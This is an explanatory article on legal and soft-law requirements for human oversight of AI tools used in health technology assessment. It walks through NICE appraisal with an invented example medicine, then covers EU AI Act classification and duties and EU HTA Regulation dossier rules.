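# Legal requirements for human oversight of AI in health technology assessment

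## What is health technology assessment, and where is AI used in it?

Health technology assessment (HTA) is a structured review of the clinical, and often economic, evidence on a medicine, device, test or procedure. Public bodies conduct or commission these reviews to help health systems decide whether to pay for a technology, and how much. The US Office of Technology Assessment published its first HTA report in 1976, and the international network of HTA agencies now has more than fifty members. England's HTA body is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and Germany, France and Canada have similar bodies.

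Health technology assessment is separate from licensing. A medicines regulator, in the UK the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, decides whether a company may sell a medicine. An assessment body asks how much better the medicine is than the treatment patients get now, and usually whether the difference is worth the price. The two processes overlap. The government guide *Introducing medicines in the NHS in the UK* advises companies to approach NICE before they apply for a licence, because NICE starts its work before then.

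An assessment evaluates a technology for a defined use, such as one medicine for one stage of one disease. The committee does not consider individual patients' cases. According to NICE's *What is technology appraisal guidance?*, the doctor still makes the choice for each patient and must think the treatment clinically right. Requests for a single patient go through other channels. In Scotland, for example, a doctor can ask the local health board for a medicine that the national assessors have not recommended, according to Cancer Research UK's *Access to treatment*.

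Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation is the best-known European safeguard against automated decisions. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) describes it as a right of individuals not to be subject to solely automated decision-making. This right fits HTA poorly because an HTA committee decides about a medicine, not an individual, even though its decision may affect thousands of patients.

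### An invented cancer medicine, from dossier to funding

Examplinib is an invented tablet for advanced lung cancer, and the figures about it are also invented. It goes through the steps in NICE's *How we develop technology appraisal guidance*.

NICE begins with a scope, which defines the patients, the question and the comparators (the treatments examplinib might replace). The company then submits a dossier of evidence. For a cancer medicine, the dossier typically contains the company's own trial, a systematic review of every relevant study, a statistical comparison with rival drugs that no trial has tested directly against examplinib, and an economic model.

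NICE commissions one of seven university groups, known in this role as the external assessment group, to critically review the dossier. The group's report goes to an independent committee of health professionals and people who know the concerns of patients and carers. The committee meets in public and hears from clinical and patient experts. If the committee is inclined to refuse examplinib, or to allow it for fewer patients than the licence does, NICE publishes a draft, takes comments for four weeks and reconvenes the committee. The company, patient groups and professional bodies can appeal against the final version.

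Much of the argument is about the cost of each extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY) that a treatment provides. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts for less. Suppose the model estimates that examplinib costs an extra £24,000 per patient and adds 0.8 QALYs. Dividing the cost by the benefit gives £30,000 per QALY, which is within the range of £25,000 to £35,000 that NICE now applies. If the true benefit is 0.6 QALYs, the figure rises to £40,000, and NICE is less likely to recommend the tablet at that price. Committees weigh other things as well, but a modest error in the estimated benefit can change their decision.

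If the committee recommends examplinib, Regulation 7 of *The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Constitution and Functions)* (2013) obliges NHS bodies to fund it, normally within three months. NICE's *Implementation flowcharts* give commissioners, the NHS bodies that buy care, 30 days for cancer medicines, though this shorter deadline is not in the text of Regulation 7. The minister may set the cost-effectiveness threshold but may not direct the substance of a recommendation. If the evidence is too uncertain, a medicine can go into managed access, which funds it temporarily while more data are collected. NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, around 70 a year.

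Other countries split the roles differently, and often the assessment body only advises a ministry or an insurer. In the European Union, a new cancer medicine also goes through a joint clinical assessment, but member states still decide price and coverage.

### Where AI can enter

AI can now be used at almost every step examplinib goes through. Most of the recent interest is in generative AI, especially large language models, which produce text or computer code from written instructions. It is hard to establish how much companies already use it. NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) reports that, as of October 2025, NICE had not knowingly received a company model built with generative AI. NICE's delivery plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, says NICE believes industry is using AI in several parts of HTA.

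**Search and screening.** Language models can write the search strings for medical databases, and machine-learning tools can sort the thousands of records that come back. NICE's *How this position statement was developed*, the background to its policy on AI in evidence, treats these as the better-established uses. Wrongly excluding a paper is more serious than wrongly keeping one. A reviewer will probably discard an irrelevant paper after reading the full text, but nobody later in the process will see an excluded paper unless an assessor happens to know of it.

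**Data extraction and risk of bias.** A model can extract survival figures and side-effect rates from published papers, though NICE regards this use as less well established. A person can check an extracted number against the paper. Risk-of-bias judgements are harder to verify, because reviewers must decide whether the way a trial was run could have distorted its result, and two competent reviewers can disagree. They consider, for example, whether doctors knew who got which drug and why patients dropped out. NICE nonetheless lists critical appraisal, which includes this judgement, among the tasks with high potential for AI support, but warns of unresolved copyright and licensing questions.

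**Synthesis and economic modelling.** Language models can write the code for combining trial results and for the economic model itself. NICE's innovation laboratory tried this with two specialist firms. In one test, NICE and the firm Estima Scientific gave a tool a written outline and the input data of an existing NICE model on medicines that cause dependence, and had it rebuild the model. The tool made three errors in 1,500 lines of code and reached the same conclusion on cost-effectiveness. However, total costs and QALYs were off by 23% with one language model and 37% with another, and a third could not run the task. All three language models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current tools. Estima attributed most of the gap to different modelling assumptions, which a reviewer who checks only for coding errors would miss. For examplinib, a 25% fall in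 the QALY gain would raise the cost per QALY from £30,000 to £40,000.

In another test, an AI tool applied NICE's checklist to an asthma model. The tool and a human economist agreed that the model passed 12 of the 14 checks. The tool failed the model on one check that the economist had passed, because a person had set the model up incorrectly for that check. The remaining check did not apply.

Companies can use AI models to write summaries and technical reports, and assessors can use the same technology. AI may therefore be used on both sides of a review whose value depends on the two sides being independent. *Mock EAG-Style Reviews Using Generative AI to Anticipate HTA Critique*, by Irfan, Srivastava and colleagues, describes a system built at a consultancy that reads a company's submission and NICE's scope, then drafts the criticisms and clarification questions an external assessment group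 might raise. A company could use it to anticipate these before submitting. NICE's *HTA Lab projects* describes two more cautious pilots, neither of which affects live guidance. In one, a company prepares an AI-assisted version of an old submission. In the other, an external assessment group reviews an AI-assisted submission using its standard methods.

AI can also be used to produce evidence before anyone assembles a dossier. It can select trial participants, turn free-text hospital notes into data, or generate an artificial control group where a placebo would be unethical. To an assessor, this evidence looks like ordinary clinical data unless the company explains how it was produced.

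Opinions about AI are firmer when it comes to the committee's own deliberation. *Advancing the use of artificial intelligence in health technology assessment activities* (Trowman, Boysen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 forum of 94 delegates from agencies, payers and industry, who agreed that AI should not replace committee deliberation. There is less agreement on whether AI should support it. In Citeline's *AI Could Be Used ‘In The Deliberation’ Of HTA Reviews In England*, Páll Jonsson of NICE urged the field to imagine a new process from scratch instead of speeding up the old one. *The Future of AI-Enabled Health Technology Assessment*, a NICE project by Merchant, Yosef and colleagues presented in November 2026, was closer to the forum's view. Its stakeholders favoured starting with low-risk tasks under human oversight, and did not think AI that reasons about evidence was ready for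 routine use.

### AI as the tool and AI as the product

AI can also be the thing under assessment, as well as a means of producing or reviewing evidence about a tablet. NICE says it has published 17 evaluations of AI-based medical devices since 2023, including tools that help to detect fractures. These evaluations inform whether the NHS should buy the software, and the person whose oversight matters is the clinician using it. *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) advises NICE to evaluate the clinician and the software together as one intervention. Oversight of a fracture tool protects patients in a clinic, whereas oversight of AI that screens studies protects the reliability of a dossier, so a law may cover one use and not the other.

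The word "manufacturer" makes this worse. NICE uses it in its ordinary sense, for the company that makes the technology under evaluation, but in a discussion of AI it can also mean the software firm. A duty on "the manufacturer" to ensure human oversight would therefore fall on different companies depending on the reading. The following terms distinguish the two.

| Term | In the examplinib case | Other names in use |
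|---|---|---|
| Health technology developer | The company that makes examplinib and submits the dossier | Manufacturer, company, sponsor |
| Tool provider | The firm that supplies the AI screening or modelling tool under its own name | Provider (EU AI Act), vendor |
| Deployer | Whoever uses the tool under its own authority: the company, its consultants, the university group or NICE | User |
| Assessment body | NICE | HTA agency, HTA body |

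One organisation can hold two of these roles, as when a drug company builds its own screening tool.

### What human oversight means

Human oversight means the arrangements that let a competent person understand, check, correct or reject an AI system's output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines it similarly in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as at least one person actively monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The EDPS had in mind systems that make decisions about people, such as benefit claimants, so its definition needs some adapting to fit a tool that makes thousands of small choices about papers.

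The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* describe three approaches to human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in every decision. In the examplinib review, for example, a reviewer confirms each exclusion the tool suggests. With a human on the loop, the tool makes the decisions, and the reviewer monitors its overall performance and steps in when something looks wrong. A human in command decides whether and when to use the tool.

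Laux instead distinguishes overseers by when they act. First-degree overseers can change an output before it becomes the decision, while second-degree overseers correct it afterwards, for example by going through the system's logs. On-the-loop checking often relies on samples, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) mentions 10% of decision logs as a possible rate. If a screening tool has wrongly dropped five studies on examplinib, a random 10% sample of the dropped records has only about a 41% chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵). Sampling works well for detecting a tool that fails often, but poorly for finding rare errors. The checklist also recommends that more than one person independently review high-stakes decisions, as systematic reviewers did long before AI.

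Effective oversight requires more than a name on an approval form. The EDPS adopts four conditions for it from Sterz and colleagues: the system must offer a way to intervene, and the overseer must have the relevant information, real authority to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. The last condition is delicate in HTA because the person checking a company's AI often works for that company.

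### Legislation, public law, soft law and contract

Rules about oversight differ in the consequences of ignoring them. Legislation, such as Regulation 7 and the EU AI Act, is directly binding. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk.

Under general public law, courts require public bodies in any field to stay within their powers, follow a fair procedure and decide rationally. This law applies to NICE because it is a statutory body whose functions come from the Health and Social Care Act 2012, as its *Standing orders* set out. These principles are not specific to AI, and they do not bind a private drug company in the same way.

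Soft law is official guidance that shapes conduct but is not directly enforceable as legislation. Examples include NICE's position statement on AI and the EDPS checklist, which carries a notice that it is not a formal compliance test. A company that ignores such guidance does not breach any statute, but the committee may trust its dossier less. A document's form does not always show whether it is binding. The NHS must fund what a NICE technology appraisal recommends, whereas NICE expects professionals only to consider its clinical guidelines.

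A contract binds those who sign it. The manual chapter *Developing the guidance* allows stakeholders to discuss confidential evaluation documents with one another only after the others have signed NICE's confidentiality agreement. Licences for journal articles work similarly, and NICE has made its plan to test AI on literature reviews conditional on copyright approval. An analyst who pastes examplinib's unpublished trial results into a public chatbot may therefore breach an agreement without breaking any law on AI.

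## Does the EU AI Act's oversight duty apply to assessment tools?

The EU AI Act's oversight duty probably does not apply to most tools used in HTA. The Act requires human oversight only of high-risk systems, and the nearest high-risk category covers tools used to judge whether a person is eligible for a public service. HTA committees instead judge medicines and devices. However, a tool that helps to decide one patient's request for funding probably does fall into that category.

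The Act does not govern NICE's appraisals for England. It can still apply to a British company, because it covers providers and deployers outside the EU when someone in the EU uses their system's output. If the makers of examplinib run an AI literature search in London and put the results in a dossier for German assessors, the Act applies to that use. The company's obligations then depend on how the Act classifies the tool.

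### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 is mainly about design. As it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, it obliges the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system, where that is technically feasible, and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the overseer to:

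- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it misbehaves;
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

If a literature-screening tool were classed as high-risk, its maker would have to give reviewers a way to see and restore the papers it had excluded, and tell them how often it misses relevant ones. Article 14 would not require anyone to check every exclusion. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, and it allows exceptions even there. Article 14 therefore does not require the old practice of having two reviewers screen each paper. Its stated aim is to limit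 risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is narrower than an assessor's aim, so unreliable evidence matters under Article 14 only if it leads to one of those harms.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An analyst who may not overrule the tool lacks the necessary authority, however well trained. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, which have to describe the oversight measures. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities. When it uses a system listed in Annex III of the Act to help make decisions about people, it must tell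 them so.

Public authorities must also register their use of most of these systems in an EU database, and they may not use a system that its provider has failed to register. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and the assessment must describe how human oversight will work. Within these limits, deployers can organise their staff as they like.

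### How the Act classifies a tool

The Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or recommendations. Machine-learning screeners and large language models both meet this definition. A spreadsheet that applies fixed formulas probably does not, even if a language model wrote the formulas. The Act therefore regulates the AI system that generates an economic model, but not the economic model itself.

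The Act also excludes systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A university's experimental screening tool might qualify. A commercial tool that companies use to prepare reimbursement dossiers probably would not, because research is not its only purpose. General-purpose chatbots would not qualify either, because they were not developed specifically for research.

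Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk class. The first covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs an independent conformity assessment. This route matters for AI in medical devices. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas that range from biometrics to the administration of justice. The list is exhaustive and does not include HTA. The closest entry is point 5(a), which covers AI systems intended for use by or on behalf of public authorities to evaluate individuals' eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services.

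The most detailed official reading of this text is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Article 6 gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software firm Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have published one by early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But in its briefing *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to follow the Commission's approach.

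Point 5(a) covers only tools intended for use by public authorities or on their behalf. The Commission follows case law in counting both state administration and private bodies with special powers to perform public services as public authorities. Most assessment bodies in the EU would probably qualify. A contractor acts on an authority's behalf if the authority delegates work to it or asks for its support in specific cases, so a university group that reviews a dossier for an assessment body would also be covered. A private firm that acts for itself, or to meet its own legal obligations, does not act on an authority's behalf. Point 5(a) therefore probably does not cover a drug company's own AI tools, whatever they do, because the company prepares the dossier for itself.

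The person requirement is harder for HTA to meet. A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company or other legal entity. Where an Annex III entry refers to natural persons, the European Commission excludes systems intended to assess only companies. *Essential Services*, a page on the Commission's website, gives the same examples for point 5(a) as the draft guidelines, and these examples are the closest to HTA.

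| What the tool does | Commission's view | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses companies' claims for reimbursement of costs | Outside point 5(a) | The claimant is not a natural person |
| Identifies people in need of preventive care | Outside, if the output does not affect access | The tool does not judge eligibility |
| Decides which applications for healthcare need an in-depth external examination | High-risk | This first sorting is a decisive step towards access |
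| Allocates limited home-care hours among eligible people | High-risk | Priority affects who gets care |
| Summarises medical reports for a case handler | Inside point 5(a), but exempt | The handler must still review the relevant information |

None of these examples mentions HTA, so applying them to it is an inference. The word "reimbursement" in the example of companies' claims may mislead, because the Commission seems to mean a company asking for its costs back, whereas in HTA the word usually means a health system's agreement to pay for a product in future. The reasoning behind the example fits HTA better, because a dossier on examplinib is a company's case for a product, and no patient has applied for anything.

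### Human review and the exemptions

A tool that falls within Annex III can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3), if it meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as removing duplicates;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
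- it performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching.

A tool that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about people, such as their health. The provider decides whether its tool is exempt. If it concludes that the tool is not high-risk, it must document its reasons before putting the tool on the market, and it must still register the tool.

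Human oversight alone does not take a tool out of Annex III. In the European Commission's view, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is on the list, and a person's involvement cannot change that purpose. If it could, a provider could avoid the legal duty of oversight simply by requiring a person to approve the tool's output. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's application for care. The case handler makes the decision and remains responsible for it, but the chatbot's answers materially influence the result.

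This seems to conflict with the exemption for summaries of medical reports, where the Commission mentions that the case handler must review the information. The two positions are consistent if human review is treated as evidence of how much of the evaluation the tool performs. A summary is only preparatory when the handler has to read the relevant reports anyway, whereas a tool that recommends an answer for the handler to approve has still done the evaluation.

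The distinction is weaker in practice than it sounds, because a summary can leave out a finding that would have changed the decision, and a busy case handler may not check the full report. Elsewhere, the Commission denies the exemption for narrow procedural tasks to tools that label material as more or less useful, although writing a summary also requires judging which material is useful. A provider that relies on this example would need to show that the handler consults the reports.

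### Three tools put to the test

A literature screener that sorts studies for an assessment of examplinib is probably not high-risk. An assessment body may well be a public authority, but the tool evaluates research papers, not people's eligibility for care. The provider therefore probably does not need an exemption, and the exemptions would not offer much protection. The Commission would not treat a tool as performing a narrow procedural task if it scores or ranks material, or labels it useful or less useful, as a screener does. A tool that only removes duplicate records would have a much stronger case for exemption.

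An economic-model generator also does not evaluate patients' eligibility for healthcare, because its estimates are for a population and inform a judgement about a product. Using patient records to build the model would make data protection law apply, but the tool would still not be evaluating those patients' eligibility. If a public insurer adapted the generator to estimate how much a named patient would gain from examplinib, and used the estimate to decide whether to pay, the tool would be evaluating a person for access to healthcare. It would probably also be profiling that person, and profiling would rule out any exemption.

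Suppose a public insurer in the EU uses AI to assess individual funding requests. The tool reads a doctor's request for a medicine that is not normally funded, compares the patient's records with the funding criteria, and recommends approval or refusal. This use has all the elements of point 5(a) of Annex III: a public authority, a natural person, a healthcare service and a judgement about eligibility. Having a medical officer make the final decision would not exempt the tool. A tool that only translated the request could be exempt, and so could one that summarised it for an officer who also read the records.

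Connecting AI tools can change whether the oversight duty applies. The Commission treats several AI systems, including AI agents that work together, as one system when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. If the insurer linked an evidence screener to its funding-request tool, so that the selected studies fed into each recommendation, the screener could become part of a high-risk system. A separate screener that does not contribute to those decisions would not be part of that system.

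General-purpose assistants are a harder case because the European Commission, in the general part of the draft, treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. Article 26 applies to deployers of high-risk systems, so, read literally, it might impose the full set of deployer duties on an assessment body that used such an assistant only to screen papers, even though that use would pose none of the risks that made the assistant high-risk. The draft's general principles do not resolve this. A dedicated screening tool with a clearly stated purpose avoids the problem.

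### The argument from whole patient groups

There is a serious argument that this reading is too narrow. If an assessment body restricts examplinib to patients whose tumours have a particular mutation, everyone else with the disease loses normal access to the drug. A case handler who later turns down one of those patients is only applying the restriction. The AI-generated model that supported the restriction may have had more influence on that patient's care than any tool the case handler uses, and an error in the model would affect every patient in the group.

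An example from the European Commission supports this argument. Point 5(c) of Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems under this point include one that predicts the yearly medical costs of a risk group and sets the premium for its members, even though the prediction concerns a group.

The comparison is not exact, because the insurer's system sets the price each member pays, while an HTA recommendation produces a rule that someone must still apply to each patient. The Commission describes an eligibility evaluation as generally based on pre-defined criteria, which HTA helps to set. AI for designing life insurance products may be a closer comparison. The Commission leaves it outside point 5(c) if it does not assess risk or set prices in individual cases, even though product design may determine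 what insurers later offer.

Article 7 of the Act also supports the narrow reading. It lets the Commission add uses to Annex III, within the eight existing areas, if they pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider, among other factors, whether the harm could affect many people or fall disproportionately on a particular group. The harm a flawed assessment could do to patients is therefore a good reason to consider adding HTA to the list, but a weaker reason to read HTA into wording about the eligibility of natural persons. The Court of Justice could still take a broader view, particularly for a country where a recommendation leads automatically to funding or refusal.

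### What applies to tools that are not high-risk

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems within the Act's scope. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators gave the burden on smaller firms as one reason, and said strict duties did not suit every kind of provider and deployer.

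The duty in Article 4 extends to other people who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, so it can cover a consultant who runs a screening tool for a drug company. The measures must take account of what people already know and the context in which they use the system. For an HTA team, that might mean training on how screening tools miss studies or how language models invent references. But Article 4 does not require anyone to check an output, so an organisation could comply while leaving the tool unsupervised. The new Article 4a, which permits some uses of sensitive data to detect bias, does not require oversight either.

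Article 50(4) comes closer to an incentive for human review. A deployer that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or manipulated it. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

An assessment report on a public website could well come under this rule. Its main purpose is to inform a payer or ministry, but agencies also publish reports so that patients, doctors and companies can see the reasons for a recommendation. If an assessment body had a language model draft the public summary of its examplinib report and posted it without review, it would probably have to label the text. It would not need to do so if an assessor reviewed the draft and the body took editorial responsibility for it. The rule does not apply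 to a confidential dossier that only assessors read, because the dossier is not published.

The exception lifts a duty of openness when there is human oversight, which is an odd result for HTA. Readers of a reviewed report may never learn that AI wrote part of it, although they might want to know this when they judge the report. Article 50 does not specify how thorough the review must be or require a record of it, so an assessment body relying on the exception would be wise to record who reviewed the text and what they checked. The exception does not affect other disclosure rules, so an assessment body can still require companies to declare their use of AI. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July.

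Article 50(2) imposes a related duty on the makers of generative tools, who must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, unless the tool only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. An assessor may therefore be able to detect that a tool generated part of a dossier, but the mark would not show whether anyone had checked that part.

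### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them. The dates that matter for HTA are below, taken from the amended Act and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy duty, in its original form |
| 27 July 2026 | Weaker literacy duty |
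| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 transparency duties; enforcement of AI literacy |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generative tools already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for Annex III systems, including those under point 5(a) |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for high-risk AI under the product route |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

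A high-risk system that is already in service when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For example, if the public insurer starts using its funding-request tool in January 2027 and the design stays much the same, the provider and the insurer have until that date to comply. If the tool first goes into service in January 2028, the duties apply from the start. The Commission's draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems because they predate the final amendment.

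It is unclear what counts as a significant change in design. The Act's list of definitions includes "substantial modification", a term used elsewhere in the Act, but not this phrase. Providers of tools built on language models may replace the underlying model several times before 2030, and one of those replacements could bring the deadline forward.

The legislators blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. A system that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, listed only one such standard, on quality management for AI providers, with the rest still in development. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, separate from its guidelines on classification. Until it does, the provider of a funding-request tool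 can read what an overseer must be able to do, but has little official guidance on how to show that the oversight works.

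## What does EU health technology assessment law require?

EU law on health technology assessment requires people to carry out and endorse every joint clinical assessment, but it does not require anyone to oversee the AI tools that assessors or companies use. The main statute, *Regulation (EU) 2021/2282* (2021), has applied since 12 January 2025 and hardly mentions AI. The HTA Coordination Group, which consists of member state representatives, asked companies for human oversight in principles it adopted in July 2026. These principles are soft law and do not cover the assessors' own work.

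A joint clinical assessment compares a new technology's clinical effects and safety, but not its cost, with those of existing treatments, so that each country does not have to repeat the work. Companies already have to go through one when they apply for an EU licence for a cancer medicine with a new active substance, such as examplinib, or for a gene, cell or tissue therapy. The requirement extends to medicines for rare diseases in January 2028 and to other centrally licensed medicines in January 2030. The European Commission selects which medical devices to assess from certain high-risk products. MedTech Europe's *EU Joint Clinical Assessment for medical technologies* (2026) reports that the Coordination Group has agreed on the first two, both cardiac implants.

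Few assessments have been completed under the HTA Regulation so far. Barbuto (2026), in *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation*, counted 18 assessments begun by late June 2026, one of which was complete. According to Redacción Médica's *Europa guía su evaluación de tecnologías sanitarias* (2026), the Commission had published its sixth report, on an ovarian cancer treatment, by 1 December.

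### Who carries out a joint clinical assessment

The Coordination Group delegates the detailed work to a subgroup of national and regional assessment bodies, whose representatives must have appropriate HTA expertise. The subgroup appoints an assessor and a co-assessor from different member states. If the Group has already formally advised the company on its trial plans, the assessors must normally be different from those who gave the advice.

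| Who | Task | Limit on the role |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor, with the co-assessor's help | Proposes the scope; drafts and revises the report | May not judge the technology's overall value |
| Subgroup | Appoints the assessors, settles the scope, comments on drafts and finalises them | Must give patients and experts a chance to comment |
| Patients, clinical experts and other experts | Comment on the scope and the draft report | Must be free of conflicts of interest |
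| Health technology developer | Submits the dossier; points out technical and factual errors in the draft | May not comment on the results |
| Coordination Group | Reviews and endorses the report | Cannot block a report for lack of consensus |
| European Commission | Checks the dossier, reviews the procedure and publishes the report | Stays out of the scientific content |

The Regulation assigns the role of assessor to a member of the subgroup, and the members are organisations rather than individuals. Ireland's National Centre for Pharmacoeconomics and Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care conducted the first published assessment, according to *Joint Clinical Assessment, Evolving National HTA Guidance and Methods* (2026). The Regulation therefore makes an institution answerable for the draft and lets that institution decide which of its staff check what.

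*Advancing cooperation in health technology assessment in Europe* describes the Coordination Group as ultimately responsible for endorsing the results of joint work, but the Group has limited power to stop a bad report. It tries to reach consensus, and if it fails, the report incorporates the dissenting scientific opinions and still counts as endorsed. A member state that suspected a serious error in the examplinib report, whether made by a person or an AI tool, could explain its objection in the report but could not prevent endorsement.

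National bodies provide a further check. They must give the report "due consideration" and attach it to their own assessment, but they draw their own conclusions about the medicine's added value and can run extra analyses.

Article 5 bars representatives and outside experts from having financial or other interests in the developers' industry that could affect their independence. Representatives must update their declarations of interests every year and declare relevant interests before each meeting. If the Commission finds a conflict of interest, the representative may not join the discussion, take part in the decision or receive information on the agenda item concerned.

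These rules were written for people and are hard to apply to software. A firm may sell the same screening tool to an assessment body and to the company under assessment, but it has nothing to declare under Article 5 because it is neither a representative nor an expert. The Coordination Group must still act independently and impartially, so it has a reason to ask about such links. The duty of professional secrecy is easier to apply. It binds representatives and experts even after they leave, and it covers what they enter into a chatbot.

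Article 4 requires the Group to ensure that joint work is of the highest quality and follows international standards of evidence-based medicine. This requirement is broad enough to justify strict rules on checking AI output, but the Group chooses the procedures.

### What the company must submit

The company's main duty is to submit a dossier that covers the scope of the assessment, which reflects what the member states jointly want to know. Under Article 9, the dossier must meet four requirements:

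- the evidence is complete with regard to available studies and data that could inform the assessment;
- the company has used appropriate methods to analyse the data and answer every research question;
- the presentation is well structured and transparent;
- the underlying documents are there, so that the assessors can verify the information.

For medicines, Annex I also lists what the dossier must contain, including unpublished studies the company sponsored, information on trials it abandoned, the results of its literature search and a description of the methods it used to develop the dossier.

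The four requirements apply however the company does the work, because the Regulation mostly governs what the company submits and has far fewer rules on how the company must produce it. If an AI tool wrongly excludes a relevant trial of examplinib, the dossier is incomplete, even if a careful reviewer approved every exclusion. If the tool finds every relevant trial and the documents allow the assessors to verify this, the dossier can meet the completeness requirement even if nobody supervised the tool.

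The timetable makes automation attractive. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1381* (2024), which sets the detailed rules for medicines, normally gives the company 100 days to submit a dossier after it receives the scope and the request, or 60 days for accelerated licence applications and new uses of some existing medicines. The company must search at least Medline and the Cochrane trials register, as well as trial registries, patient registries and earlier HTA reports. The searches may be no more than three months old when it submits the dossier, so it cannot simply reuse an old review.

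The Commission then normally has 15 working days to check the dossier against Article 9, and may consult the assessors. If something is missing, it makes a second request, which the company must usually answer within 15 days, or seven if the gap is minor. This check is much more likely to detect a missing appendix or an unanswered research question than one relevant paper among thousands of exclusions, though the assessors can later search databases and registries themselves.

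If the dossier still fails after the second request, or arrives late, the Coordination Group must discontinue the assessment. The Commission publishes its reasons and a list of what the company did not submit, and national bodies must take that statement into account. Member states normally may not ask for evidence that a company has already submitted at EU level, but after a discontinuation each of them can, so the makers of examplinib could face separate demands from many countries.

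The Regulation does not provide for fines. The Group may restart a discontinued assessment within six months of the original deadline if a member state forwards the missing evidence and the dossier then passes the Commission's check. Three of the 18 assessments that Barbuto counted had been discontinued, but not necessarily because the dossiers were poor, since an assessment also ends if the company withdraws its licence application or the licensing procedure ends in a refusal.

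### Where the legislation mentions AI

The Regulation mentions AI once, in Article 7's criteria for choosing medical devices for joint assessment. One criterion is whether the device includes software that uses "artificial intelligence, machine learning technologies or algorithms". This criterion concerns AI as the product under assessment, not as a tool for preparing dossiers.

The articles of the implementing regulation for medicines do not mention AI, and neither do the template's instructions on searching for and selecting studies. The recitals of the implementing regulation for devices, the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2086* (2025), do not mention it either. The Commission adopted both implementing regulations after chatbots were in wide use, so the age of the main Regulation, which predates ChatGPT, cannot explain these omissions.

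The law neither permits nor prohibits AI by not mentioning it, and some of its general wording clearly covers AI. The binding dossier template for medicines requires details of all software used in the data analysis. A company that used a language model to write or run the statistical comparison of examplinib with its rivals would have to report this, just as it would report a conventional statistics package. The duty to describe methods should also cover AI screening, since a description implying that people had read every abstract would be false.

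### What the General Principles ask for

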